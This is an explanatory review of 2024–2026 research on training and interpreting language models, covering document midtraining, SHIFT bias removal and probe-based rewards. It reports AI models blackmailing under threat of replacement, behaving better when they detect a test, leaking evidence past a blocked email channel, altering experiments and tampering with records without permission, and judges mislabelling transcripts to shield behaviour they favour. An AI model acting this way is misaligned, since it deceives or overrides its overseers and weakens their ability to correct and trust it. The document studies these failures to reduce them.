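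None of the stories were about blackmail. Many described ordinary but awkward conversations in which the AI stayed calm, set boundaries and didn't dwell on its mistakes, with narration that explained its decisions. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the stories' attention to psychological health matters, but accept that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

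The effect also survived later training. The researchers prepared four versions of a smaller model, three of them trained on the constitution documents, and gave each the same reinforcement learning against harmful behaviour. The versions that began with better behaviour kept their lead. However, the models, even Opus 4.5, still gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?". A model may learn how Claude should behave without fully treating that character as its own.

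### Model spec midtraining

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) studied document training more systematically in *Model Spec Midtraining*, using models that outsiders can download. A model spec, like a constitution, describes how a model should behave. Midtraining takes place after the original training on general text and before fine-tuning. The model is first trained on synthetic documents about the spec, then on example conversations in which an assistant follows it.

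In a toy experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a small Llama model on the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Beforehand, one copy had been trained on documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. The cheese preferences fit both motives, and the documents determined which one the model learned.

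The same approach worked on misconduct by agents. Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They gave models simple conversations as examples and tested them as email agents facing replacement. Misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% on Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% on Qwen3-32B. When they instead left out the documents and fine-tuned on conversations that included written reasoning about the spec, the models misbehaved 48% and 14% of the time, respectively.

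The documents' advantage can disappear with enough fine-tuning examples. When Li and colleagues increased the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000, the Qwen3 models trained on written reasoning scored nearly zero with or without the documents, so the test was too easy to show a difference. For Qwen3, the documents may mainly have reduced the number of examples needed, by a factor of about ten.

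Li and colleagues also compared a spec of five rules with two longer versions of equal length, one that explained the values behind each rule and one that added more detailed rules. Both longer versions reduced misbehaviour, but the explanations worked better against one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action. On Qwen2.5, this happened in 20% of cases with the short spec, 12% with the extra rules and 2% with the explanations. The result supports Anthropic's emphasis on reasons, but it also shows that more detailed rules can help.

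Other researchers have had less success. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examined whether stories about dangerous AIs can make AIs dangerous. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) summarises OpenAI's findings as mixed: the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during later reasoning training, and realistic tests showed no clear improvement. The Google DeepMind team tried midtraining for many weeks without a good result and often damaged the model's abilities. Its early models could list the traits in the documents but did not reliably show them in conversation.

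Baines and colleagues looked for conditions that would break the method. Their models assigned trading crews to voyages, either by following the rules of a fictional charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. One model read 190 million tokens of documents about the charter and then trained on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the right one under the charter. When the charter later required a more expensive crew, the model followed it 90% of the time. After the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Yet when asked about the charter in conversation, it endorsed the rules about as often as before.

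The charter model also had trouble following rules that were described in its training documents but not demonstrated. Some of the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. Training on the documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% on the largest model, and from 26% to 37% on a smaller one. The setting is artificial, most results come from a single training run, and Baines and colleagues expect large AI companies to have better methods than theirs.

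These findings are consistent with Anthropic's result that the effects of its documents survived reinforcement learning, because that training targeted harmful behaviour and so pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. Baines and colleagues tested later training that pushed in other directions. Anthropic's developers can't assume that training for coding or other tasks will always be consistent with the constitution, and Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) use a more direct method in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They reward beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, and report that the improvements extend beyond the areas used in training.

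### The failures that remained in summer 2026

Two months after Anthropic described its correction, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) cast some doubt on the perfect scores. A model may behave well because it recognises a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity that represents this recognition in Sonnet 4.5, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. Most of the improvement remained, but some seems to have depended on the model noticing the situation was artificial. Sonnet 4.5 was trained on test-like scenarios, so the figure may not apply to later models.

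Lynch and colleagues also looked for new kinds of misconduct. They wrote fictional workplace scenarios, had an AI auditor play the other characters, and read the transcripts for serious failures. Opus 4.5, the first released model to receive the new training, had scored 0% on the honeypots but failed in one of these scenarios. It played an assistant at Anthropic that found evidence against a published safety claim. It reported the problem internally, and the company's leaders told it to drop the matter. Later it tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It then gave the evidence to a hesitant junior employee, told her how to pass it on, and helped her write a post to researchers at other companies.

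In another scenario, a model objects to an experiment it has to run. None of the five Claude models secretly sabotaged the work in 20 runs each, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 of 20. But Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 13 of 20 runs and told the team it had done so. In a scenario about fraud, Opus 4.6 tampered with company records in 8 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 20 for the newer Opus 4.8 and none for Sonnet 4.6. With only 20 runs, a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

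In the whistleblowing and experiment cases, Claude overrode people for reasons it thought were good, not to save itself. Teaching a model to reason about ethics might make it more willing to act on its own conclusions, but the case studies cannot show whether it does, because they do not compare training methods. Models from other companies also intervened in the experiment, and Lynch and colleagues had looked for situations that would provoke failures, partly by adjusting them against particular Claude models.

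Mislabelling is a further failure, and it matters more as models do more of the work in corrections like this one, because the result then depends more on honest labels. At Anthropic, people chose the behaviour to correct, designed the datasets, wrote the hidden instructions and decided which results to pursue. Models wrote and filtered the scenarios, answers and documents. Kutasov and colleagues describe trying many versions of a dataset as one of the most important parts of the work, and later projects hand that search to AI agents as well.

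Lynch and colleagues gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether Claude had followed its instructions. The correct answer was always no. The researchers also told the judges that developers would use the transcripts marked "no" to train future models against such behaviour. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of its judgements. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that developers would instead use the transcripts marked "yes", the error rate fell to 16.7%. Models from other companies made far fewer errors, though the transcripts concerned AI welfare and surveillance, subjects on which Claude models may have particularly strong views.

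The filter for the blackmail data was probably less prone to this problem, because a judge that disapproves of blackmail has no reason to mislabel it. The risk is greater when a developer wants to correct a behaviour that the judge considers right. A more exact definition of following instructions reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7%, but the model then gave no valid label in 75.6% of its judgements, mostly because it refused to choose. A developer can at least see a refusal and have a person judge the transcript, whereas a wrong label would enter the training data unnoticed.

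## Removing a gender shortcut from an occupation classifier

If every nurse in a classifier's training data is a woman and every professor is a man, the classifier can score well by detecting gender instead of occupation. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) deliberately built such a classifier, then corrected it with SHIFT, a method in which a person examines features inside the model and deletes those unrelated to the task. SHIFT lets a person inspect each feature before deciding whether to delete it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic changed training data and rewards without knowing which internal features would change.

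The biographies came from Bias in Bios, a dataset with labels for both occupation and gender. The biased set contained only male professors and female nurses. The balanced set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The classifier was a linear probe that took as input the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, averaged over all the words in a biography. The researchers trained the probe on the biased set and left the language model unchanged. Because occupation and gender always coincide in the biased set, more training on it could not teach the classifier to predict occupation rather than gender.

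### Reading the features one by one

Marks and colleagues attached sparse autoencoders to many components of Pythia and looked for the features that mattered to the classifier. A feature matters if setting it to zero changes the classifier's error:

effect of feature i = m(x with fᵢ = 0) − m(x)

m(x) = −log C(y|x)

Here fᵢ is the activity of the feature, and C(y|x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct occupation y given biography x. Each autoencoder has tens of thousands of features, and rerunning the model for every one would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients at ten points between each feature's actual value and zero. The effects of 67 features exceeded the researchers' threshold.

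They then examined each of the 67 features by looking at the passages of general text that activated it most strongly and at the words whose probability changed most when they deleted it. One feature responded to words about women in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so they deleted it. Another responded to "RN" and "nurse", and they kept it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to occupation and set them to zero whenever the model read a biography.

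In an optional last step, they retrained the probe on the same biased data. Retraining could have taught it the shortcut again, but the deletions had removed much of the gender information it would need.

All the results below are for the balanced set. A classifier that ignores gender should agree with it 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Correct occupation | Agreement with gender | Accuracy in the worst of the four groups |
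|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons deleted, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Probe limited to 20 occupation keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 features deleted, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 features deleted, chosen by reading | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, with the probe retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
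| Probe trained on the balanced set | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

According to the project page for *Sparse Feature Circuits*, SHIFT works as well as training on balanced data. This is true of average accuracy after retraining, but accuracy on the worst group is still slightly higher with balanced training.

### Repairs, breakages and a missing control

The averages conceal a cost. Let c be the accuracy for people who fit the pattern in the biased set, and d the accuracy for female professors and male nurses, who do not. As the balanced set has equal numbers in each group, the two averages are:

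correct occupation = (c + d) / 2

agreement with gender = (c + 1 − d) / 2

Solving these for the untreated classifier gives c = 99.3% and d = 24.5%. After the deletions, c falls to 92.5% and d rises to 84.5%. SHIFT corrects many answers about people who don't fit the pattern but introduces some errors about people who do. On these figures, it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 10% of the biographies belong to female professors or male nurses. Retraining lowers the threshold to about 6%. A developer might still accept lower overall accuracy in exchange for fairer treatment of the minority, but a test on data like the biased set would make the correction look harmful.

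Marks and colleagues also tried to apply SHIFT to neurons, the model's own units, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. This problem is common, according to Zhang and colleagues, because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Machine-learning researchers rated the interpretability of the most influential features at an average of 81.5 out of 100, and that of the most influential neurons at 36.0. Even deleting 55 neurons that an algorithm chose using the balanced labels recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

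It is harder to say how much reading the features contributed. Marks and colleagues point out that deleting the 55 features they chose by reading gave the same average accuracy as deleting 55 chosen with the balanced labels. But both sets came from the same 67 features, so they share at least 43. The higher accuracy in the worst group, 76.0% against 62.9%, is better evidence that the reading helped. The comparisons do not include the natural control, which is to delete 55 of the 67 features at random.

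The researchers who read the features also knew that the shortcut was gender, because they had built it themselves. SHIFT does not require this knowledge, since the reader only judges whether each feature is relevant to the task. A stronger test would use readers who had to discover the shortcut.

Gender may also have been an unusually easy shortcut to remove. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that deleting only the ten features closest to the model's input, which respond mostly to individual words, gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% in the worst group. Deleting only the other features gave 84% overall and 58.5% in the worst group. The post also describes a correction that uses no features. Removing pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training a new probe gave 93.7% accuracy. That probe used an earlier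 layer of the model, so the comparison is not exact, but for this shortcut a list of words seems to have worked at least as well as SHIFT. A word list requires someone to know the shortcut and be able to write it down. SHIFT would be more useful for a shortcut nobody had thought of, or one that does not depend on particular words, but this experiment tests neither.

### Replacing the reader with a second probe

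*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) turned SHIFT into an automatic test of sparse autoencoders called spurious correlation removal. A second probe, trained to predict gender, replaces the person who reads the features and judges whether they are relevant to occupation. An algorithm ranks the features by how much they contribute to this probe's output and sets the top k to zero, with k = 20 in the main results.

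*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives more of the procedure. The test leaves the biased occupation probe as it was and adds the autoencoder's reconstruction error back after the deletion, so that only the chosen features change. The score is the share of lost accuracy that the deletion recovers:

score = (accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

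By this formula, the 55 features that Marks and colleagues chose by reading would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86, and the 55 neurons would score 0.44. These scores cannot be compared with those in SAEBench, which tests other models and deletes a different number of features from a single layer. SAEBench also does not test whether its ranking yields better features than a human reader would choose. The nearest such comparison is still the original one, in which the reader matched or beat an algorithm that had access to the gender labels.

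The automatic version also requires the developer to know the shortcut in advance, because it trains a probe on labels for it. A developer who has labels for both gender and occupation can often balance the training data instead, which gave 93.0% accuracy in the original experiment without deleting any features. The automatic ranking is therefore most useful for correcting a classifier when biographies that break the pattern are too scarce to train on, or when the classifier cannot be retrained. SAEBench instead uses the ranking to test whether an autoencoder concentrates a concept in a few features.

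Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features. For most designs, a larger dictionary lowered the score. They attribute this to feature splitting, in which one broad feature breaks up into several narrow ones. For example, a small dictionary might have one feature for women, while a larger one has separate features for women's names, for "she" in a medical text and for "she" in an academic one. Deleting 20 features from the larger dictionary therefore leaves more of the concept in place. Raising k did not remove the disadvantage. The exception was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow features together and generally improved with size.

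A learned feature can also miss some examples of its concept. An autoencoder's feature for words that begin with S may miss an arbitrary few of them because more specific features respond to those words instead. A reader who saw only the strongest examples would label the feature correctly and not notice the gaps. The dictionary may also fail to capture parts of the activations. In the original experiment, the autoencoders left 1–15% of the variance unexplained. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), which later mapped a classifier of the same kind, still had to include some of these unexplained remainders because they affected the answer.

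Researchers disagree about how far to trust such scores. Karvonen and colleagues consider spurious correlation removal one of their clearer measures. Matryoshka and similar designs led by 30–40% on it, but this advantage disappeared on a smaller language model. Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, and Garriga-Alonso say in *SynthSAEBench* (2026) that current benchmarks on language models are too noisy to detect improvements in design. An audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), reports that the spurious-correlation test uses only two datasets.

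### Deleting bias from a chat model

Unlike a classifier, which has one narrow output, a chat model has to keep its legitimate knowledge about people while it loses a stereotype. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether automatic deletion can achieve both in Gemma-2-9B. They asked the model to assign a gender or race to names, which requires real knowledge of how people use names, and to assign a gender, race or level of education to 41 occupations. They measured bias as the KL divergence between the model's answers and a reference. The reference was an even split for gender and race, and US labour statistics for education, since occupations do differ in the education they require.

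Shan and Mueller compared two main ways of ranking features. Attribution, which is similar to the method used in SHIFT, estimates how much a feature contributes to the model's answer. Correlation measures how closely a feature's activity follows a demographic label. An algorithm then deleted the top 100 features in each layer without a person filtering the list first.

The better way to rank features, by attribution or by correlation, depended on the kind of bias. With attribution, deleting features found on the gender-and-name task reduced gender bias by 6.1% and raised accuracy on names by 0.8%. The equivalent deletion for race reduced bias by 34.2% but lowered accuracy on names by 2.1%. For education, deleting features ranked by attribution increased bias by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's degree" almost regardless of the occupation. Ranking by correlation instead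 reduced education bias by 30.7%. But when Shan and Mueller used correlation on race and occupation, accuracy on names fell by 14.5% with little improvement in bias. Deleting the features that both rankings selected could raise race bias by more than 95%.

The improvement for race was also uneven. Divergence from an even split fell by 1.27 for engineers but rose by 0.36 for janitors. A developer who looked only at the average would miss that the correction had made some stereotypes worse.

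Reading the features might not have prevented these failures. Many of the top attribution features responded to formal writing, technical terms and academic language, with no explicit reference to race or gender. A person looking for demographic features would probably have kept them. SHIFT's reader might have kept them too, since technical language looks relevant to an occupation. A label can accurately describe what activates a feature without showing what the model uses it for.

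Shan and Mueller's methods do not include deleting features at random, so some of the smaller gains, such as the 6.1%, may not depend on which features they chose. They found which ranking suited each bias by trying them all on the tasks. A developer with a new bias would need to do the same, then test the best one on new examples. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) cite the study as an example of targeted editing but caution that changing individual features directly may give limited or unstable control.

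### Labels written by AI agents

If a person spent five minutes reading each feature, the 67 in SHIFT would take under six hours. Shan and Mueller deleted 100 features per layer, or 4,200 across Gemma's 42 layers, and reading those would take 350 hours for one ranking of one bias.

AI agents could do much of this work. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system with two agents. When a person names a topic, the first agent runs statistical tests to find features that are more active on texts about it. A language model then screens these candidates and keeps 0.2% to 4% of them. The second agent proposes a label for a feature, writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and revises the label based on the results. The system records each label and its test results,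 so a person can check why the agent chose the final label.

The tests can show that a feature's label is misleading. A language model that saw only the strongest examples for one feature labelled it as being about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, but further testing showed that the feature responded mainly to informal French. A mistake like this could lead someone using SHIFT to delete a feature because they think it detects a topic, when it actually detects a language.

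Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared the first label with the revised ones on seven measures. A revised label ranked highest for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the agent could revise each first label up to four times. With four revisions, a random ranking would put a revised label first 80% of the time. The result for Claude is close to that and comes from only 60 features. A fairer test would compare the first label with the final one on texts that the agent had not used for its revisions. The comparison also included no labels written by people, so it does not show whether an agent could replace SHIFT's reader.

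Some features need more than one label, so the system reports several. One feature, for example, responded both to code and equations and to terms from medical research. If a feature in the occupation classifier similarly combined gender with nursing, SHIFT's reader would have to either delete useful evidence about the occupation or keep part of the shortcut.

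## Four interpretability methods tested on missed medical emergencies

A language model's activations can contain the information needed for a correct answer even when its reply is wrong. A developer who finds that information might be able to strengthen it and so correct the error. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of doing this on medical triage, the task of deciding which patients need urgent attention.

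The researchers gave two small models 400 short cases. A physician wrote 200 of them, and the rest were anonymised messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Three physicians judged every case and classed 144 as hazards and 256 as benign. The hazards include anaphylaxis and suicide risk, but also less urgent matters such as prescription problems and privacy concerns.

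One model, Steerling-8B from Guide Labs, passes its predictions through named concepts that a user can turn up or down. The other, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, is an ordinary chat model. Both had to identify whether a message contained a hazard and recommend an action. Software then searched each reply for phrases such as "call 911" and "call your doctor", and counted a detection if it found one. Steerling detected 51 of the 144 hazards (35%) and Qwen 65 (45%).

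### How each method worked

The researchers chose the target and the four methods, and algorithms picked the concepts, features and vectors. For concept steering, an algorithm selected the 20 concepts whose activity differed most between the hazards Steerling had detected and those it had missed. The case being corrected was left out of this comparison so that it could not influence the choice. The researchers then set the 20 concepts to one of five levels between 0 and 1 while the model wrote its reply.

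The best of the five levels was 0, which switched the concepts off, even though they were associated with hazards. On the physician-written cases, this corrected 17 of 85 misses and broke 25 of 47 correct detections. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 misses and broke 29 correct detections. A milder version, which set each concept near the top of its usual range in detected hazards, corrected 19 and broke 24.

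These figures look much like what would happen if an unreliable model were asked again. Steerling flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the benign cases, so it barely distinguished them. If a disturbance makes such a model answer afresh, and it flags about a third of cases each time, it will correct about a third of its misses and break about two thirds of its correct detections. The random concepts corrected 31% of the misses and broke 62% of the correct detections. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes Steerling as a base model that was not trained to follow instructions, so it may not have understood the task at all. Basu and colleagues did not train a probe on Steerling, so there is no evidence that it contained hazard information to strengthen.

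The method also acted on only part of the model. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes three routes to the output: named concepts, concepts that the model discovers on its own, and a remainder. Basu and colleagues changed only the 33,732 named concepts, not the 101,196 others that Guide Labs lists. They found that 99.92% of the named concepts' activations were below 0.01, and concluded that these concepts contributed very little. Guide Labs reports that named and discovered concepts together account for over 84% of the output. Both findings could be correct if most of that share comes from the discovered concepts.

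Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports more success with concept control. In the company's own test, the method reduced the share of harmful prompts that produced a harmful answer from 80% to 29%. Guide Labs suppressed harmful concepts and copied in the concept pattern of the reply "I cannot help with that". But every prompt in that test was harmful, so the same refusal was always right. A triage correction has to change replies to missed hazards without changing replies to routine messages.

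For the second method, Basu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 14 of Qwen, because none was available for this model. In a statistical test, 3,695 of its 16,384 features were associated with hazards. The researchers took the top 20 and held each at its average level in cases where the model had correctly detected a hazard, then at twice that level. Neither setting corrected any wrong answers or made any correct answers wrong, and a control with random features didn't either.

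Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but report no measurements from those layers. An intervention that was too weak, or that a software fault kept from reaching the model, would also give zeros in all three conditions. The autoencoder was also poorly trained, so its failure is little evidence of what a well-trained one could do. It learned from 62,662 token activations, fewer than four per feature, all from the 400 test cases. About 1,455 features were active on each token, when only a few should be.

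The remaining two methods, activation patching and vector steering, are the same kind of steering. Both add αv to Qwen's activations at the last word of the text, where v is the average difference in activations between detected and missed hazards, scaled to a length of 1. They differ in which layer they change. For patching, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next word, and tracked words such as "911" and "emergency". They chose layer 22, where the rankings of these words differed most between detected and missed hazards. For vector steering, they chose layer 23, where a probe was best at telling hazards from benign cases.

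The table compares each method's net result (corrections minus breakages) with that of a random change of the same strength.

| Intervention | Misses corrected | Correct detections broken | Net | Net of random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 | −3 |
| Autoencoder features held at their average | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 | 0 |
| Patching, α = 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 | none |
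| Patching, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 | none |
| Vector steering, α = 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 | 0 |
| Vector steering, α = 5 | not given | not given | +10 | −6 |
| Vector steering, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 | none |

The best evidence that the vector's direction matters is the result at α = 5, where a random vector of the same length broke more answers than it corrected. The random control was not run at α = 10, where steering did best, because it would have exceeded the study's four-hour limit on computing time. Kelkar and colleagues found that random vectors can differ widely in their effects, so a single random direction is a weak control.

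Even the +15 may be too high, because the researchers tested each vector on the same 144 hazards they used to build it, without the precaution they took with the concepts. A vector of 3,584 numbers averaged over so few cases will partly reflect details specific to them. The vector might still work on new patients, but showing that would require a held-out test.

The counts also leave out false alarms. A vector that pushed Qwen towards recommending urgent care in every case would correct many misses and lose few correct detections, but it would also send healthy people to hospital. Basu and colleagues report no steered results for the 256 benign cases. Only 12 of the 200 real messages were hazards, so at a net gain of 15 in 144, steering would catch about one more. If it also raised the false alarm rate by five percentage points, it would add about nine false alarms. A clinic might accept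 that trade, but it would need to know how many false alarms to expect.

### The hand-written prompt

The study includes one correction written by a person, which is a sentence added to the prompt. The sentence begins "Pay careful attention to any signs of clinical urgency" and names drug interactions, allergic reactions, suicidal thoughts, risks to children and emergency symptoms. The researchers tested it only on Steerling. They plot the share of misses it corrected but do not give the number, and they do not report how many correct detections it turned into misses.

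This is a weak comparison, because a base model may not treat the added sentence as an instruction. Qwen, which was trained to follow instructions, would have been the better model to test. *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, a study of 23 models, suggests that a prompt can help with this kind of task. A fuller prompt, with explicit expectations and worked examples, improved the weaker models so much that expensive models no longer had a systematic advantage over cheap ones. Some models still rated patients as less urgent than the experts did, which is the error Basu and colleagues wanted to correct.

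### How large is the gap between detecting and correcting?

Basu and colleagues conclude that Qwen "knows" far more about hazards than it acts on. Their evidence is a probe on layer 23 with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 98.2%. This is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen hazard higher than a randomly chosen benign case. Qwen's replies detected 45.1% of the hazards, and the researchers subtract this from the AUROC to get a gap of 53 percentage points.

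AUROC measures how well the probe ranks cases, regardless of the threshold for calling a case a hazard, whereas sensitivity, the share of hazards detected, depends heavily on that threshold. A model could rank every case perfectly and still detect only 45% of hazards if it very rarely recommended urgent action. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison because the study provides it for both the probe and Qwen's replies. The probe classified 96.3% of the 400 cases correctly, 26 points more than Qwen's replies, which were right in 281 cases (70.3%).

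Part of this smaller gap comes from the software that scored the replies by checking them for listed phrases. The prompt said that a care coordinator had shared the message, so Qwen often answered in the third person, with phrases such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which were not on the list. With a better list, the software counted 105 of the 144 hazards (72.9%) as detected, so about half of the original misses were probably adequate replies in unexpected words. Basu and colleagues argue that this does not bias the steering results, because the same software scored every condition. However, they built the steering vectors from the difference between replies that the software had recognised and replies it had not. A vector may therefore partly push the model towards the listed phrases instead of towards better judgement.

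The probe may also have used a shortcut, much as the occupation classifier used gender. Physicians wrote 92% of the hazards, while 73% of the benign cases were real patient messages. A probe that simply labelled every physician-written case a hazard and every patient message benign would have an AUROC of about 83%. The probe on the first layer, where the model has done little processing, reached 96%, which suggests that word choice and style were enough to classify most cases. Testing the probe on the physician-written cases alone would show how much of its success depends on the source, but the study reports results only for all 400 cases together.

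The probe also had the advantage of being trained on the physicians' labels, while Qwen had only a short prompt describing what counted as a hazard. Some of the remaining difference may therefore reflect these particular physicians' threshold for calling something a hazard.

The study also did not steer along the direction that the probe relied on. The probe separates hazards from benign cases, whereas the steering vector separates detected hazards from missed ones. The cosine similarity between the vector and the direction from benign cases to hazards was 0.50, an angle of 60 degrees. The experiment shows that one plausible vector corrected few errors, not that the information found by the probe is unusable.

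A gap between detecting errors and correcting them probably exists. Genadi and colleagues also found one when they steered Gemma against sycophancy. But the triage results come from one task and two small models, and *SteeringControl* (2025), which tested the same Qwen model, found that success depends on the combination of method, model and behaviour. Basu and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for evidence that an interpretability tool helps to correct errors as well as find them, which is sensible even if the gap is much smaller than 53 points.

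They also suggest using the probe more simply, to flag doubtful cases for a person to review. If the probe stayed accurate on new messages, a clinic would not need to steer the model. Their other main suggestion is to change the model itself by using internal readings during training.

### Probes as a training reward

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this for hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and used the open model Gemma 3 12B. Fact-checking long answers during reinforcement learning is expensive, since each answer contains dozens of claims, so the researchers taught probes to imitate the fact-checker:

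1. Gemma answers questions that need long factual replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, marks each claim as supported or false.
2. Two probes learn from these labels. One locates claims in Gemma's activations, and the other estimates whether a claim is false.
3. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma decides whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a short response.
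4. Two further probes, which have learned from Gemini's verdicts on such responses, score the retractions and corrections.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the responses with high scores more likely.

The reward multiplies the probe's score by two ratings from the original Gemma, one for the response's readability and one for staying on topic. This reward is used to train the model, whereas *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* used its probe only to help select among finished answers.

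The trained model, together with the probes that monitor it, produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original. For each flagged claim, the model wrote 32 responses, and the system kept the one that the probes scored highest. Of the 58 points, 10 came from more accurate first drafts. Another 35 came from inserting the responses while the model was still writing its answer, which made it more careful with later claims. The remaining 13 came from the responses correcting the claims they addressed.

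Most of the improvement therefore depends on keeping the monitor running. A developer who released the trained model without the probes would reduce hallucinations by 10%. Monitoring the original model and inserting its responses, without any training, reduced them by roughly 30%. Training clearly adds something, but the largest part of the effect resembles that of a prompt, because the model reads its own corrections and adjusts.

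The monitor also caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. The model corrected 22% of those caught, retracted 36%, and handled the other 42% badly.

Training changed scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks by no more than about one point, but the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, against 63.6 before, so it did not reduce its hallucinations by claiming less. In rare cases, repeated insertions made the text break down.

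The strongest argument for the method is its low cost. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000. The probes still needed Gemini's labels at the start, so they reduce the need for expensive supervision but do not eliminate it.

A model trained against a probe may learn to fool the probe instead of improving. To guard against this, the researchers read the activations from a frozen copy of the original Gemma, which training could not alter. They then used Gemini rather than the probes to judge the final answers, and it found fewer false claims. However, the probes had been trained using Gemini, so both would miss any false claim that Gemini habitually accepts. The researchers checked labels by hand. They acknowledge that longer training might still teach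 the model to evade the probes.

One of their comparisons bears directly on the claim that models contain more than they express. They generated 256 responses for each hallucination, then selected the best either with the probes or by asking Gemma to grade each response from 1 to 10. Selecting with the probes was nearly 15 percentage points more successful. Unlike the 53-point gap, this result compares a reading of the model's internals with its stated judgement on the same task and measure. But only the probes had been trained on Gemini's verdicts, which may explain some of the difference.

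### Inspecting the data before training

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with Goodfire's, used features one step earlier, to predict what a model will learn from a dataset. The team studied Dolci, a public collection of answer pairs, each with one preferred and one rejected answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on such pairs to make the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. If the preferred answers happen to contain more emojis or flattery, the model learns to produce those too.

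The researchers ran both answers in each pair through a sparse autoencoder and grouped features that tend to be active together. They then looked for groups more active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, either across the whole dataset or for one kind of prompt. A language model wrote a description of each group, and a person browsed the examples and decided which behaviours were unwanted.

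To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci and measured which features changed in its answers. The predictions for the whole dataset explained 90% of the variation in the changes (R² = 0.9), and those for particular kinds of prompt explained 58%. Unexpectedly, the search also found pairs that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and after DPO it refused fewer of them. Other pairs taught it to flatter users who proposed speculative physics, or to add links to sensitive answers. Almost all of these links were invented. In this work the autoencoder helped people choose a target, which it can do even if its features are poor at steering.

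Once a person has chosen a behaviour to remove, the training can change in several ways. Developers can delete the examples that teach it, or add a prompt that asks for the behaviour during training, so that the model attributes it to the prompt. They can steer the activations while the model trains. Or they can subtract the behaviour from the reward, which Bhalla and colleagues call reward shaping. The mathematics is simplest for the last option. If training maximises a reward r, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model π₀, the ideal result is

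π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

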